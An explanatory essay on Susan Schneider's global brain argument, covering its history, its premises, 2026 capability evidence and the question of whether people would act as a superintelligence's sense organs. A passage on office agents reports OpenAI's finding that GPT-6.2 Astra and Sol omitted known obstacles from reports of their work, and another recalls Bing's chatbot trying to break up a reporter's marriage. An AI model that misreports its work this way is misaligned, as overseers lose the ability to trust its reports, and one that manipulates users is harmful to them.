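# The global brain argument and whether people would become the sense organs of a superintelligence

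## What the global brain argument claims and where it came from

The global brain argument is a philosophical argument about what becomes of people as artificial intelligence (AI) spreads through the internet. Susan Schneider, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, gave it its present form. Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues that AI services will keep getting smarter, that they will link up with people and devices into one or more systems of planetary scale, and that anyone who connects to such a system becomes part of it. (LLMs are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.)

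A commuter's phone sends its position to a map service, which combines it with thousands of others to estimate traffic speed. She posts a photograph of a flooded underpass. On the train she asks a chatbot whether her employer has to pay her for the lost hour, and she marks the answer as unhelpful. Each time, some company's AI services receive new information, and she gets back a new route, a selection of posts or another answer.

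In Schneider's view, the commuter may already be a working part of a system far larger than her phone. It is less clear what kind of part she is. If the services around her grew into a system that could outthink any person, would she serve it mainly as a sense organ, telling it what is happening in the world?

### The basic terms

A *superintelligence* is an AI that outperforms people in every kind of thinking, from social skills to mathematics. Schneider takes the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and treats it as hypothetical. Her argument doesn't require a superintelligence, because it also covers AI systems that are far better than people at some things and clearly worse at others. She puts today's chatbots in that group.

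An *AI agent* is a program, often several language models working together, that pursues a goal through a series of steps with little supervision. Schneider's example is a virtual office of language models that divide the work of writing a scientific paper. She calls such a system an agent because it makes decisions and acts on them without someone directing each move. She isn't claiming that it has free will, or even beliefs and desires.

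A *node* is any concrete thing that gives a network sensory input or computes something for it. Servers and humidity detectors are nodes, and a person can be one too. Some nodes, such as a fixed camera trained on a beach, only send data to the network. Others also respond to what the network sends back, and Schneider calls these dynamical nodes, or d-nodes. The term *sensory transducer* is narrower and means something that turns events in the world into signals a system can use, as the retina does with light and a microphone does with sound.

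Schneider expects a global brain to be a *complex adaptive system*, a system of many adjusting parts with no single centre directing the whole. An economy is the usual example. A baker who raises her prices when flour becomes expensive is adapting to the economy and, together with millions of others, producing it. Schneider lists five marks of such systems. Their elements learn from experience, the whole responds to events inside and outside it, it organises itself, control lies to some degree with the interacting elements, and the behaviour of the whole can surprise people who know the elements well. A global brain could still qualify if most of its traffic ran through large data centres.

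The surprising behaviour is a case of *weak emergence*. Schneider uses the philosopher David Chalmers's definition, on which a feature of the whole is weakly emergent if it arises from the lower level but is unexpected given the principles that hold there. For example, a traffic jam can creep backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. The jam consists only of cars and drivers, and a good simulation of the drivers would produce it, but few people would guess it from the rules of driving. Strong emergence is the much bolder idea that facts about the whole cannot be derived from the parts even in principle. Schneider relies only on weak emergence, so her argument does not require a mysterious group mind separate from the machines.

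### From world encyclopaedia to web mind

The comparison of society with a living body is very old. Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist at the Free University of Brussels, has worked on the modern version of it since the 1990s. *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, his 2011 historical review, sorts his predecessors into three groups: those who regard society or the whole planet as an organism, those who want to build a universal network of knowledge, and those who expect evolution to produce a level of organisation above the individual. Authors differ a good deal on what people are supposed to do in the larger system.

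In *World Brain* (1938), a collection of essays and lectures, H. G. Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia that would be kept up to date and open to everyone. Full copies would be held in places as far apart as Peru and Iceland so that no local disaster could destroy it. He hoped that a shared picture of reality would help to keep the peace. Wells wrote of an "all-human cerebrum", but the people in his scheme are mostly readers who use the brain and benefit from it.

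The French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin gave people a larger role in the idea, as minds that contribute thought to the whole. He and the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky popularised the word *noosphere* for the sphere of human reason, on the model of "atmosphere" and "biosphere". *The Phenomenon of Man*, which Teilhard wrote in the 1930s and which was published in 1955, after his death, describes evolution as a rise in complexity that ends in the unification of consciousness.

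The phrase "global brain" comes from Peter Russell's 1982 book of that name. Russell held that human society was nearing a threshold of size and complexity past which a higher level of mind would arise, much as a mind arises from enough nerve cells in a brain. Using a theory of living systems, he judged that human society had 18 of the 19 characteristics of an organism. It lacked only reproduction, since humanity has not yet colonised another planet. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel points out in *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence* that computers had only a minor role in Russell's account. Russell put more weight on meditation and other ways of raising individual awareness.

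Heylighen and Goertzel applied the idea to the internet in the mid-1990s. Heylighen (1997) wrote *Towards a Global Brain* for a congress on the future of the senses, and opened by asking whose senses the congress meant. He thought that human senses, which most people would assume, might be the wrong level of analysis, because the deepest changes were taking place in the links between individuals, which were binding people into a larger system that would have senses of its own. He then listed the functions of a nervous system and matched each with the people and institutions that perform it for society.

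| Job | Who or what does it in society | Counterpart in the body |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Reporters and researchers | Sense organs |
| Decoding | Experts, politicians, public opinion | Perception |
| Carrying signals | Communication media | Nerves |
| Forming associations | Scientific discovery and social learning | Learning at the synapses |
| Remembering | Libraries, schools, shared knowledge | Neural memory |
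| Deciding | Governments, markets, voters | Higher brain functions |
| Passing on commands | Executives | Nerves that drive the muscles |

In this picture, everyone is a cell, but only some people act as sense organs. Sensing is a specialised job, like medicine or haulage, and other people decode information, make decisions or carry them out. Heylighen also thought the likeness to cells was still loose, because people compete and quarrel so much. He compared humanity with slime moulds and sponges, whose cells can live alone as well as together.

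He gave people another role in an experiment with his colleague Johan Bollen. They built a web of 150 words with random links between them and let visitors click from word to word. Links that many visitors followed grew stronger and neglected ones weakened, until related words were closely linked. A user could then pick clues such as "society" and "control", and the network would return the word most closely linked to both, in this case "government". Heylighen estimated that, within its tiny vocabulary, the network did about as well at this guessing game as a human player. The visitors' habits trained the system, which is close to what the commuter does when she marks a chatbot's answer as unhelpful. This role is not obviously that of a cell or a sense organ.

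The same paper comes closest to the sense-organ idea near its end. Heylighen observed that millions of people were putting what they had seen and heard on the web, and he wrote that it was as if the global brain saw through millions of eyes and heard through millions of ears. But he treated people as only the first of its senses, writing in the next paragraph that the global brain "does not even need human users to gather information". Hundreds of cameras were already sending live pictures to the web, and satellites and telescopes recorded infrared, ultraviolet and X-ray radiation that no human eye can detect.

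Goertzel's essay is undated, though its references place it around 1996. In his version, web pages are the neurons, or small groups of neurons, and the links between them are the synapses, so people are not among the brain cells. He expected the web mind to be a separate being in Phase One, which people would deal with through their computers as they might deal with a very clever foreigner, and to absorb them in Phase Two.

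Goertzel saw two ways people might join the global brain. The first is physical: people might copy their minds into computers, connect through a socket in the skull, or feed signals from the network straight into the sensory cortex. The second needs no new hardware, because people can become part of the web through their actions. As more of their work and leisure moves online, their patterns of behaviour enter what he called the potential memory of the web mind, and the web mind can influence them in return through the computer environments where they spend their time. Goertzel expected physical fusion in the long run, but admitted that this was optimistic speculation. He thought some people had already begun to join through their actions, and the commuter would be a clear case. In his account, though, she would be adding to the system's memory, which is different from sensing for it. Goertzel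 later predicted that a network of people, narrow AIs and early general-purpose AI systems would become the superintelligence before any single program or robot did.

### Schneider's version

Schneider worked on the argument in public for several years. London Futurists (2021) listed "the possible emergence of a 'global brain'" among the topics of her webinar on 28 August 2021. She says the paper began as a symposium topic in a Montreal lecture series on AI ethics in 2022. She presented it as the Petrus Hispanus Lectures at the University of Lisbon on 25 and 27 June 2024 and finished the text on 19 January 2025. The paper came out in January 2026, in an issue of the journal *Disputatio* dated November 2024.

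Schneider's global brain is primarily a system of machines, while the older one is primarily a network of people connected by machines. The Principia Cybernetica Project, an online collaboration for which Heylighen served as an editor, defined the global brain as the intelligent network that all people on the planet form together with their computers and communication links. According to the definition on the P2P Foundation's *Global Brain* page, it acts as a nervous system for humanity, and no person, organisation or computer controls it. Schneider describes an artificial system that draws on much of the internet's content and has many of the capacities of a human brain. She lists people among its components, alongside data centres, positioning systems and stationary cameras. She also allows that an organisation might control it, and gives the family of services that belong to Google's parent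 company, Alphabet, as an example of a candidate global brain. She does not claim that the internet as a whole will become one intelligence.

In *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, Heylighen presents the global brain as the outcome of long progress in which technology does more with less, institutions reduce conflict, and the web gets better at answering its users' questions. He extrapolates this trend to a point of extremely rapid change around 2040. Goertzel compares the arrival of the web mind to a birth. Schneider finds this older literature utopian, which she attributes to its writers' failure to anticipate misaligned AI, cyberattacks and social media bubbles.

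That is fair to the general tone, but less so to Russell. He told a discussion group of global brain theorists that the open question was whether the global brain would turn out sane or insane, and he likened modern society to a cancer that destroys its host. Goertzel, who reports the exchange, also quotes a 1996 satire from *Wired* magazine in which the human superorganism is a large and very stupid fungus. The early theorists worried mostly about human selfishness, while Schneider worries about the AI systems and the companies and states that run them.

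Schneider fears slow damage. She uses the story of the frog that stays in the pot because the water heats up gradually, though she concedes that real frogs apparently jump out. In her account, people come to trust chatbots that make things up and hand over their private details, while companies use what psychologists know about attention and emotion to keep them engaged. Over time, people become less able to run their own lives. A government could use the same network to watch everyone. Schneider does not think any of this is inevitable. She writes that a global brain that respected privacy could resemble Wells's encyclopaedia and warn people of natural disasters and disease outbreaks.

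Schneider says she is not attributing feelings, consciousness or self-awareness to a global brain. Proponents of the older view, as she reads them, tend to describe a collective, self-aware system. On AI consciousness in general, she recommends waiting for evidence. This matters for the sense-organ question because a system can have sense organs in the functional sense without experiencing anything through them, as a thermostat has a thermometer.

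### Being a part and being a sense organ

Schneider's claim was worded more strongly in 2022 than in the published article. She gave an online lecture on 17 May that year for the Hong Kong Catastrophic Risk Centre (2022), which announced she would argue that if several scenarios, each plausible on its own, came about before long, people would become "sensory transducers in one or more global superintelligence systems". It is unclear whether Schneider or the Centre chose those words. James Miller, whose theory of living systems Heylighen adapted for his list of jobs, had used "input transducer" for the sensing part of an organism or a society, but nothing shows that Schneider got the word from his work.

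Schneider dropped both parts of that formula in the published argument. She replaced superintelligence with a wider category that includes present-day chatbots, and sensory transducers with d-nodes. The phrase "sensory transducers" occurs once in the article, in a discussion of whether a laptop or a notebook can be part of someone's mind, where it refers to the person's own eyes and ears. Her stated conclusion is that connected people become part of a global brain, and it doesn't specify what they do there.

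Both changes make the thesis easier to defend, but they also leave a gap between being part of a superintelligence and being one of its sense organs, which readers could easily confuse. A thigh bone is part of a body but not a sense organ. By Schneider's definition, a node may supply sensory input or compute something, so a person who only did the computing would still count as a node. The commuter acts as a sense organ when she posts about the flooded underpass, because she reports an event that the services might otherwise have missed. Her verdict on the chatbot's answer is harder to classify, because it is input but conveys a judgement rather than an observation. If she spent the journey correcting a machine translation, she would be supplying finished work. Counting all of this as sensing would make the sense-organ claim trivially true, since everything that reaches a system from outside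 is input of some kind.

The inference also fails in the other direction, because supplying input to something is not enough to make the supplier part of it. A pilot depends on an airfield's weather station for information, yet hardly anyone would call the station part of the pilot. Schneider ties membership to feedback, where the network changes the person and the person changes the network, so she sets aside cases in which people merely transmit.

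Feedback does not rule out the sense-organ role, however. The brain steers the eyes as well as receiving signals from them, and they are still sense organs. People could likewise be steered by a superintelligence and still be its sense organs. To show that this would be their main role, someone would have to show that people would mainly provide input, that they would provide it better or more cheaply than devices do, and that both would remain true once the system became more intelligent than they are. The cameras and satellites Heylighen mentioned were already evidence in 1997 against the claim that people do better than devices, at least for anything a lens can pick up.

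## The premises and what follows from them

Schneider sets out the argument in four premises and a conclusion. Slightly simplified, the premises are:

1. AI keeps getting smarter until at least one AI is *hyperintelligent*. It is then either a superintelligence or a *savant system*, which is far above people in some abilities and clearly below them in others. (She calls this the hyperintelligence premise.)
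2. At least one hyperintelligent AI is a global brain. It has an integrated presence across the internet, it is a complex adaptive system, and it includes or cooperates with the leading apps and search engines. (The global brain premise.)
3. People become d-nodes in a global brain by connecting to it. (The nodes premise.)
4. If all of this happens, the connected people become part of a global brain.

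The conclusion is that connected people become part of a global brain.

A person can connect through a brain implant or a wearable computer, but an ordinary phone like the commuter's is enough. Schneider thinks implants may never spread beyond medical use, and her argument doesn't depend on them.

Schneider's working definition of a global brain has five parts. It is a hyperintelligent artificial system that

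1. is a complex adaptive system;
2. draws on a significant amount of the internet's content, such as Wikipedia, news sites and social media;
3. has many of the kinds of capacities that a human brain has, including attention, memory, prediction and face recognition;
4. includes nodes, among them stationary cameras and human users;
5. either makes decisions and pursues goals of its own, or is under the control of an organisation.

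She calls a system that sets its own goals an autonomous global brain, and one that an organisation controls a "leashed in" global brain. A system can be both, for instance if a company usually controls it but some of its parts act on their own.

Schneider believes the argument either holds today or will within several years. She considers the hyperintelligence and nodes premises already true. She finds the global brain premise hard to judge, because a global brain could have capacities that outsiders can't see. A government might, for example, run a secret system that draws on the data of public ones. If the premise isn't true yet, she expects it to become true within five to ten years, barring unforeseen circumstances. She finished the paper in January 2025, so that means between 2030 and 2035.

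Secrecy is a fair reason to be unsure whether a global brain exists now, but it also makes the forecast hard to test. Outsiders may still be unable to tell in 2035, and then no critic could show that the prediction had failed. A forecast about public services, such as whether Alphabet's products will come to adapt as one system, would be easier to check.

### Which premises do the work

The argument is valid because its fourth premise is that the conclusion follows from the other three. Anyone who accepts all four premises has to accept the conclusion, but the premises do not contribute equally.

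The fourth is nearly true by definition. A global brain includes its nodes, and Schneider names human users among them, so people who are d-nodes in such a system are already included in it. One could object that a system can include something without having it as a part, as a mailing list includes its subscribers without being made of them. But then Schneider would need a separate test of what makes a node a part, and her definition doesn't provide one.

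The nodes premise depends on the global brain premise, because people can't be d-nodes in a global brain unless one exists. Yet Schneider counts the nodes premise as true today while leaving open whether a global brain exists. The most charitable reading is that people already exchange feedback with AI services that could come to form one. Her main example is social media, where users' behaviour and what the platform shows them influence each other. That feedback is hard to deny, but it makes users d-nodes in TikTok or Facebook, and they are d-nodes in a global brain only if the platform is part of one.

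There is a similar gap between the hyperintelligence premise and the global brain premise, because a single chatbot can make the first true, while the second requires the whole network to be hyperintelligent. If a company connected one brilliant chatbot to a hundred dull services, the network wouldn't automatically become brilliant or adapt as a whole. We would need evidence that the linked systems formed a single intelligence.

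Two definitions also make the premises easier to satisfy because each contains an "or". A hyperintelligent AI may be a savant *or* a superintelligence, so present-day chatbots are enough for the hyperintelligence premise. A global brain may be autonomous *or* under an organisation's control, so a company's network can meet the definition without having its own goals. Neither choice is wrong, but as a result readers can take every premise in a weak or a strong sense.

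| | Weak reading | Strong reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperintelligence premise | Some AI is far above people in some abilities and clearly below them in others | Some AI outperforms people in every kind of thinking |
| Global brain premise | A company's linked AI services span the internet and adapt as a whole under its control | A superintelligence spans the internet, adapts as a whole and pursues goals of its own |
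| Nodes premise | People and the system influence each other through phones and apps | People and the system are so closely coupled that each constantly alters how the other works |
| Fourth premise | Connected people are parts because the definition counts users as nodes | Connected people are parts by some test that doesn't rely on the definition |
| Conclusion | People who use the services are part of a company's AI network | People become parts of a superintelligence |

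Suppose that in 2032 Alphabet's services adapt as one network, Alphabet controls it, and billions of people use it every day. Suppose also that the network is far better than people at mathematics and much worse at judging what is happening in a photograph. Every premise would be true on the weak reading, and the commuter would be part of a global brain, but there would be no superintelligence for her to be part of. A conclusion about superintelligence therefore requires the strong reading of the hyperintelligence premise.

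Even on the strong reading, the hyperintelligence premise doesn't establish that people would be connected to a superintelligence. A laboratory might keep one in a sealed data centre while the public used a separate network of savant systems. The argument therefore also requires the superintelligence to be the same system as the global brain that people connect to. The superintelligence doesn't have to be autonomous, since a company could in principle control it.

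### Savant systems in late 2026

Schneider introduced the savant category because she disagrees with a common view that AI will first reach *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly the abilities of a normal person, and then improve itself until it is superintelligent. She thinks AI could go from being uneven to being superintelligent without ever resembling a human being. She doubts that developers would ever build "strict AGI", her term for an AI whose behaviour on mental tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's, since they would have to hold back abilities that already exceed ours.

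In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) agree with her and go further. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. There are very many possible goals and environments, and they see no way to combine them into a single score that isn't arbitrary. They expect AI to remain what they call strange intelligence, which combines superhuman skill with errors that few people would make. They think this is much more likely than a superintelligence that beats people at virtually everything, because machines that work so differently from brains will probably keep some weak spots. If they are right, the strong reading of the hyperintelligence premise could stay false for a long time even as AI becomes far more capable.

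The weak reading needs a lower limit too. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) had already contrasted savants with superintelligences, but its definition of a savant covers any computing system that greatly exceeds people in one or a few domains, including a pocket calculator. On that definition, the premise was true decades ago and has little to do with recent AI. Schneider means something broader. She stresses that chatbots are general intelligences because they combine material from many subjects and can handle images and speech as well as text.

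Her examples come from the generation of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. To show that chatbots surpass people, she points out that they can find ten quotations in milliseconds or write a ten-page paper in seconds. These examples mostly show speed and volume, and a sceptic could reply that search engines were also fast. She also lists four deficits: chatbots make things up, tell users what they want to hear, reproduce the biases in their training data, and sometimes behave erratically. Her example of erratic behaviour is the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a reporter's marriage in 2023.

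By late 2026 there was much better evidence of superhuman ability. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used two independent tools to confirm that it proved the right statement, and ran it through several separate checkers.

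The checks don't establish how much of the work the AI did. Alpöge wrote that Claude, Anthropic's model, "far outpaced me near the finish line", as Mint reported in *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. This account comes from an Anthropic employee, and Claude worked with a skilled mathematician. But even if Claude's share was smaller than he suggests, helping to solve a problem that had defeated mathematicians for more than 160 years is a far stronger case than fetching quotations quickly.

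The deficits persist. In July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) introduced *ActiveVision*, a test of 85 visual problems in 17 types, such as counting tangled loops or the separate regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best of six AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% and failed every problem in 11 of the 17 types. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, although it does very well on tests of reasoning and coding. Three people is a small sample, but their scores were within a few points of one another and far above any model's. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since, so the size of the gap may have changed.

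*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google test of newer models, gives a milder picture. The test gave 18 models 544 simple questions, grouped into families of four close variants. One question shows a row of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and variants. Visual questions accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text.

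OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best consistency score, 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The exam probably understates how well models usually do on simple tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only starting questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. It is still a fair test of whether there are easy questions that the best models can't answer reliably, and there are.

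AI also has weaknesses in judgement and physical tasks. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) describes a model that was an excellent programmer but kept failing at a chess endgame task and didn't think to check its positions with the chess software it had already loaded. The paper attributes such failures to missing abilities, including monitoring one's own thinking and changing approach when something isn't working, but acknowledges that developers might soon fix this particular case. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

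AI agents are also uneven at everyday office work. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report, leading agents failed over a third of their attempts in ShellBench, a test of handling emails, calendars and receipts. In one task they overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5% of cases. The result shows that agents are unreliable, but without a human score on the same tasks, it doesn't show that they are worse than people. It does suggest that the unsteadiness Schneider noticed in 2023 persists in a less dramatic form. So does OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol model were both more likely than an earlier version to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. The finding comes from OpenAI's safety documentation, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra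 and Sol* (2026).

OpenAI's own claims are consistent with this mixed profile. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's model for the hardest projects, and OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that it "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). Mowshowitz concludes that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

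The hyperintelligence premise is true on the weak reading, which requires AI to outperform people only in some domains. It has better support now than when Schneider wrote, since those domains now include very hard mathematics. The premise is still false on the strong reading, which requires AI to outperform people in every kind of thinking, because current systems can't reliably count coffee mugs.

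Her two categories also leave a gap. An AI could have no serious deficits left, be far above people in mathematics and programming, and be about as good as they are at understanding a joke or judging a group's mood. It wouldn't be a savant, because it isn't clearly below people at anything, or a superintelligence, because it doesn't beat them at everything. Schneider says that chatbots without their present deficits still wouldn't be strict AGIs, but she doesn't say what they would be. The simplest fix is to call an AI hyperintelligent if it is general and far above people in some important abilities, whatever its weaknesses. The premise then stays true as AI improves, and superintelligence remains a separate and much stronger claim.

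Many of the remaining failures involve seeing, which matters for the sense-organ question. A savant system that is brilliant at mathematics but poor at interpreting pictures would have a good reason to ask the commuter what is happening at the underpass. But a superintelligence would, by definition, interpret what a camera records at least as well as she does, so the best present evidence for people's usefulness comes from a weakness it wouldn't have.

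### The three added premises

Even on the strong reading, Schneider's argument makes people only parts of a superintelligence. The sense-organ conclusion needs three more premises:

- Connected people serve the system mainly by giving it input.
- They supply this input better or more cheaply than devices do.
- Both remain true once the system is superintelligent.

"Mainly" in the first of these can mean that most of what a person does for the system is supply input, or that most of the system's input comes from people. Either can be true without the other. A network might get nearly all its data from satellites and cameras, while the people connected to it did little for it except answer the occasional question. Each person would then be mainly an input channel, even though people together provided little of the system's input. People might also supply most of the input but spend most of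 their effort for the system writing software or repairing its servers. The claim needs the first meaning, because calling something a sense organ describes its role in the whole.

The premise about cost explains why the system, or the company that runs it, would give people this role. The premise isn't strictly necessary, since people might remain input channels out of habit or because a law required it. But without it, someone would have to explain why a capable system kept a worse and more expensive source of information. "Better or more cheaply" also covers people who are worse sensors but cost less. The commuter is a poor traffic sensor compared with a roadside detector, but the map service gets her reading almost for nothing because she bought her own phone, keeps it charged and carries it along the road for her own reasons.

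The premise about permanence extends the conclusion to superintelligence. Evidence that people are useful to today's AI services can support the other two added premises, but it does not settle this one. A more capable system might find better uses for people, build better instruments, or have no use for people at all.

### Feedback and sensing

Schneider calls a node that only sends information, such as a humidity detector, a *u-node*, short for unidirectional node. She accepts that people can be u-nodes as well as d-nodes, but her argument that they are part of the global brain depends on feedback.

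This is awkward for anyone who also wants to say that people are sensors. A pure sensor only sends data, so the more the commuter resembles one, the less feedback there is between her and the network, and the weaker Schneider's reason for counting her as part of it. She is about as close to a pure sensor as a person can be when she dozes on the train while her phone reports its position in the background. If nothing comes back that affects her, she has no more claim to be part of the system than a passer-by filmed by a street camera.

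Schneider's definition could solve this problem, since it lists stationary cameras among the nodes of a global brain, and a fixed camera is her standard example of a u-node. By that rule, the dozing commuter is included too. But then membership doesn't depend on feedback, and calling people part of a global brain means no more than calling a humidity detector part of one.

A better reply is that the brain also controls real sense organs, so they aren't pure sensors. It steers the eyes, adjusts the pupils to the light and changes the shape of the lens to focus. Nerve fibres from the brainstem alter how strongly the inner ear amplifies sound, and other nerves set the sensitivity of the stretch sensors in the muscles. In Schneider's terms, an eye is much more like a d-node than a u-node.

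Sense organs can therefore receive feedback, but whether the feedback people receive makes them sense organs depends on what it does. The signals in the examples above help with seeing, hearing and sensing movement by changing what the organ picks up next or how well it does so. Some of the commuter's feedback does the same. If the map service asks her whether the underpass is still flooded and she looks out of the window to check, the service has directed her attention much as a brain directs an eye. Other feedback has a different purpose. A new route is meant to get her home, and a stream of amusing clips is meant to keep her watching so that the company can sell advertisements. In these cases she is a customer or an audience, even though information flows both ways.

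Two-way feedback is also not unique to people. A motorised camera that turns in response to signals from the network is in a feedback loop too. So finding that someone is a d-node doesn't settle whether she is mainly a sensor, and it gives no reason to expect a network to use her rather than a camera.

### How the uncertainties combine

The announcement of Schneider's 2022 lecture described several scenarios that were each plausible. A conclusion that requires all of them can still be improbable. The table below lists the claims needed for the strong conclusion, that people would be the sense organs of a superintelligence, with probabilities invented for illustration. Each probability assumes that every claim above it in the table is true.

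| Claim | Invented probability | Probability that all claims so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a superintelligence | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| That same system is a global brain | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| People connect to it in two-way feedback loops | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Connected people are parts of it by a test that doesn't rely on the definition | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Before it becomes superintelligent, they serve it mainly as input | 0.60 | 0.24 |
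| In that period they supply input better or more cheaply than devices | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Both remain true once it is superintelligent | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Each claim is more likely than not, given the ones before it, but the chance that all seven are true is only about 10%. The weak conclusion, that people will be part of a global brain, is much more likely, at 76%. This figure treats the existence of savant systems as certain and assigns 0.80 to the claim that a company's network becomes a global brain and 0.95 to the claim that people exchange feedback with it, which makes them parts of it by definition. Someone could therefore reasonably be confident in the weak conclusion and still doubt that people will be the sense organs of a superintelligence.

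The claims are not independent, so each probability should be estimated on the assumption that the earlier claims are true. For example, if a system already relied on people mainly for input, the most likely reason would be that they were cheap, so 0.70 may be too low for the claim about cost. Raising it to 0.95 brings the result to about 14%. The strong conclusion could also come true in other ways. A superintelligence might start to use people as sensors even though its predecessors hadn't, and anyone who takes that possibility seriously should add its probability to the result. Someone with these figures should therefore have at least 10% confidence in the conclusion, and at most 80%, because the conclusion requires that a superintelligence be built.

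A reader who expects a superintelligence to design far better sensors than people might give the last claim 0.20 instead of 0.60. With the other figures unchanged, the total falls to about 3%.

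## Whether linking many AI systems and people produces one intelligence

The global brain premise holds only if linked services, devices and people work as one intelligent system, and connecting them is not enough. The world's telephones have been connected for more than a century, but few people would call the telephone network intelligent.

Schneider emphasizes *causal integration*, meaning how strongly the parts of a system affect one another's workings. Her example is again Alphabet. Its mail, search, map and translation services each do a different job for the larger system. They work together fairly smoothly, share databases and language models, adjust to one another in real time, and develop under goals that the company sets centrally. She calls interconnected services like these an *AI megasystem*. For lack of space, she doesn't measure how integrated Alphabet's services are, though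 in a footnote she suggests integrated information theory, better known as a theory of consciousness, as one possible tool. Her readers therefore can't tell how much integration a global brain needs, or whether any existing network has it.

### What an economy has and what a brain adds

Connected parts start to look like a single system when they share information, adjust to one another, divide the work, and do things together that none could do alone. An economy does all four. If frost kills coffee plants in Brazil, the price of beans rises, so a café owner in Leeds orders less without hearing about the frost, and growers in Vietnam plant more. Farmers, shippers and roasters each do one part of the job, and none of them could make the café's espresso machine. The economy does worst at sharing information, because the café owner can tell from the price that beans are scarce but not why.

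Most people wouldn't call an economy intelligent. On Chilson and Schwitzgebel's definition, intelligence serves goals, and it is hard to name a goal that belongs to the economy itself. A café owner wants a profit and her customers want coffee. Together, people like these can produce a banking crisis that none of them wanted.

A brain also combines information to make a single decision. When a pedestrian hears a horn, sees a lorry and remembers that the road is icy, she steps back onto the kerb. Her hearing, sight and memory all contribute to one movement of her whole body, and she will probably be more careful next time.

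Heylighen argues that markets make decisions too. The coffee market does settle how much coffee the world grows, although nobody chooses the amount. But it settles only narrow questions like this one, and nobody could use it to find out whether the underpass is flooded. To count as a brain, a network would have to pool information on many kinds of question, act on the result and learn from what happened. Its goals could come from a company, as Schneider allows, but the network would still have to pursue them as a whole.

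Heylighen explains how a network might learn with nobody in charge through *stigmergy*, in which agents collaborate unintentionally by changing a shared environment. People who cut across a lawn, for example, wear a path that draws more walkers. On the web, users' activity can make the system better at answering the next query, which Heylighen calls quantitative stigmergy. In the qualitative kind, one person's contribution prompts others to add new knowledge, as a half-finished encyclopaedia article might. He finds direct counterparts of both in the brain. Both depend on agents responding to the traces others leave, so even a busy network wouldn't learn in this way if its agents ignored them.

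Integration also restricts the parts. Schneider borrows the word *dissolvence* for the freedom that things lose when they become parts of a larger whole. A cell in an animal can't do everything it could do as a single-celled organism, and people give up some freedom when they form a community. This suggests that the members of a network aren't closely integrated if they would behave in much the same way without it. The commuter would behave differently without the network, at least on days when the map service changes her route.

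### Measuring what the parts know together

A more exact approach uses information theory, which measures information in *bits*. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The *mutual information* between X and Y, written I(X; Y), is the number of bits about Y gained by learning X.

Information is *synergistic* when it is available only from its sources together. For example, a staircase light might have one switch at the top and another at the bottom, and be on whenever the two are in different positions, a relation logicians call *exclusive or*. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other, someone who sees only one switch learns nothing about the light, because the other switch is equally likely to match it or not. Each switch alone therefore gives 0 bits of information about the light,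 but both together give 1 bit, because anyone who sees both knows whether the light is on.

Information can also be *redundant*, when each source provides it separately, or *unique*, when only one source has it. In the camera examples below, the question is whether an underpass is flooded, and both answers are equally likely.

| Sources | First alone | Second alone | Both together | Kind of information |
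|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two working cameras at the underpass | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
| One working camera and one broken one | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Unique |
| The two stair switches | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | Synergistic |

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose this split as a test of whether an AI system is more than the sum of its parts. With two sources, the total information about an outcome has four components:

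I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Each source alone gives the redundant part plus its own unique part. Researchers can measure these two amounts and the total, but that gives them three equations for four unknowns, so they have to define one component separately. They often set the redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single-source amounts. For the stair light, both single-source amounts are 0, so the redundancy and both unique parts are 0 and the whole bit is synergy.

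The amount of synergy can depend on how redundancy is defined. Suppose a vault opens only if two managers both turn their keys, and each does so half the time, independently of the other. Each manager's action alone gives about 0.31 bits of information about whether the vault opens, and the two together give 0.81 bits. On the common definition, 0.31 bits are redundant and 0.50 are synergistic. Someone might object that two people acting independently share no information that could be redundant. Setting the redundancy to 0 makes 0.31 bits unique to each manager and leaves only 0.19 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas accept that no definition is best for every purpose, because some properties researchers want in a definition are incompatible.

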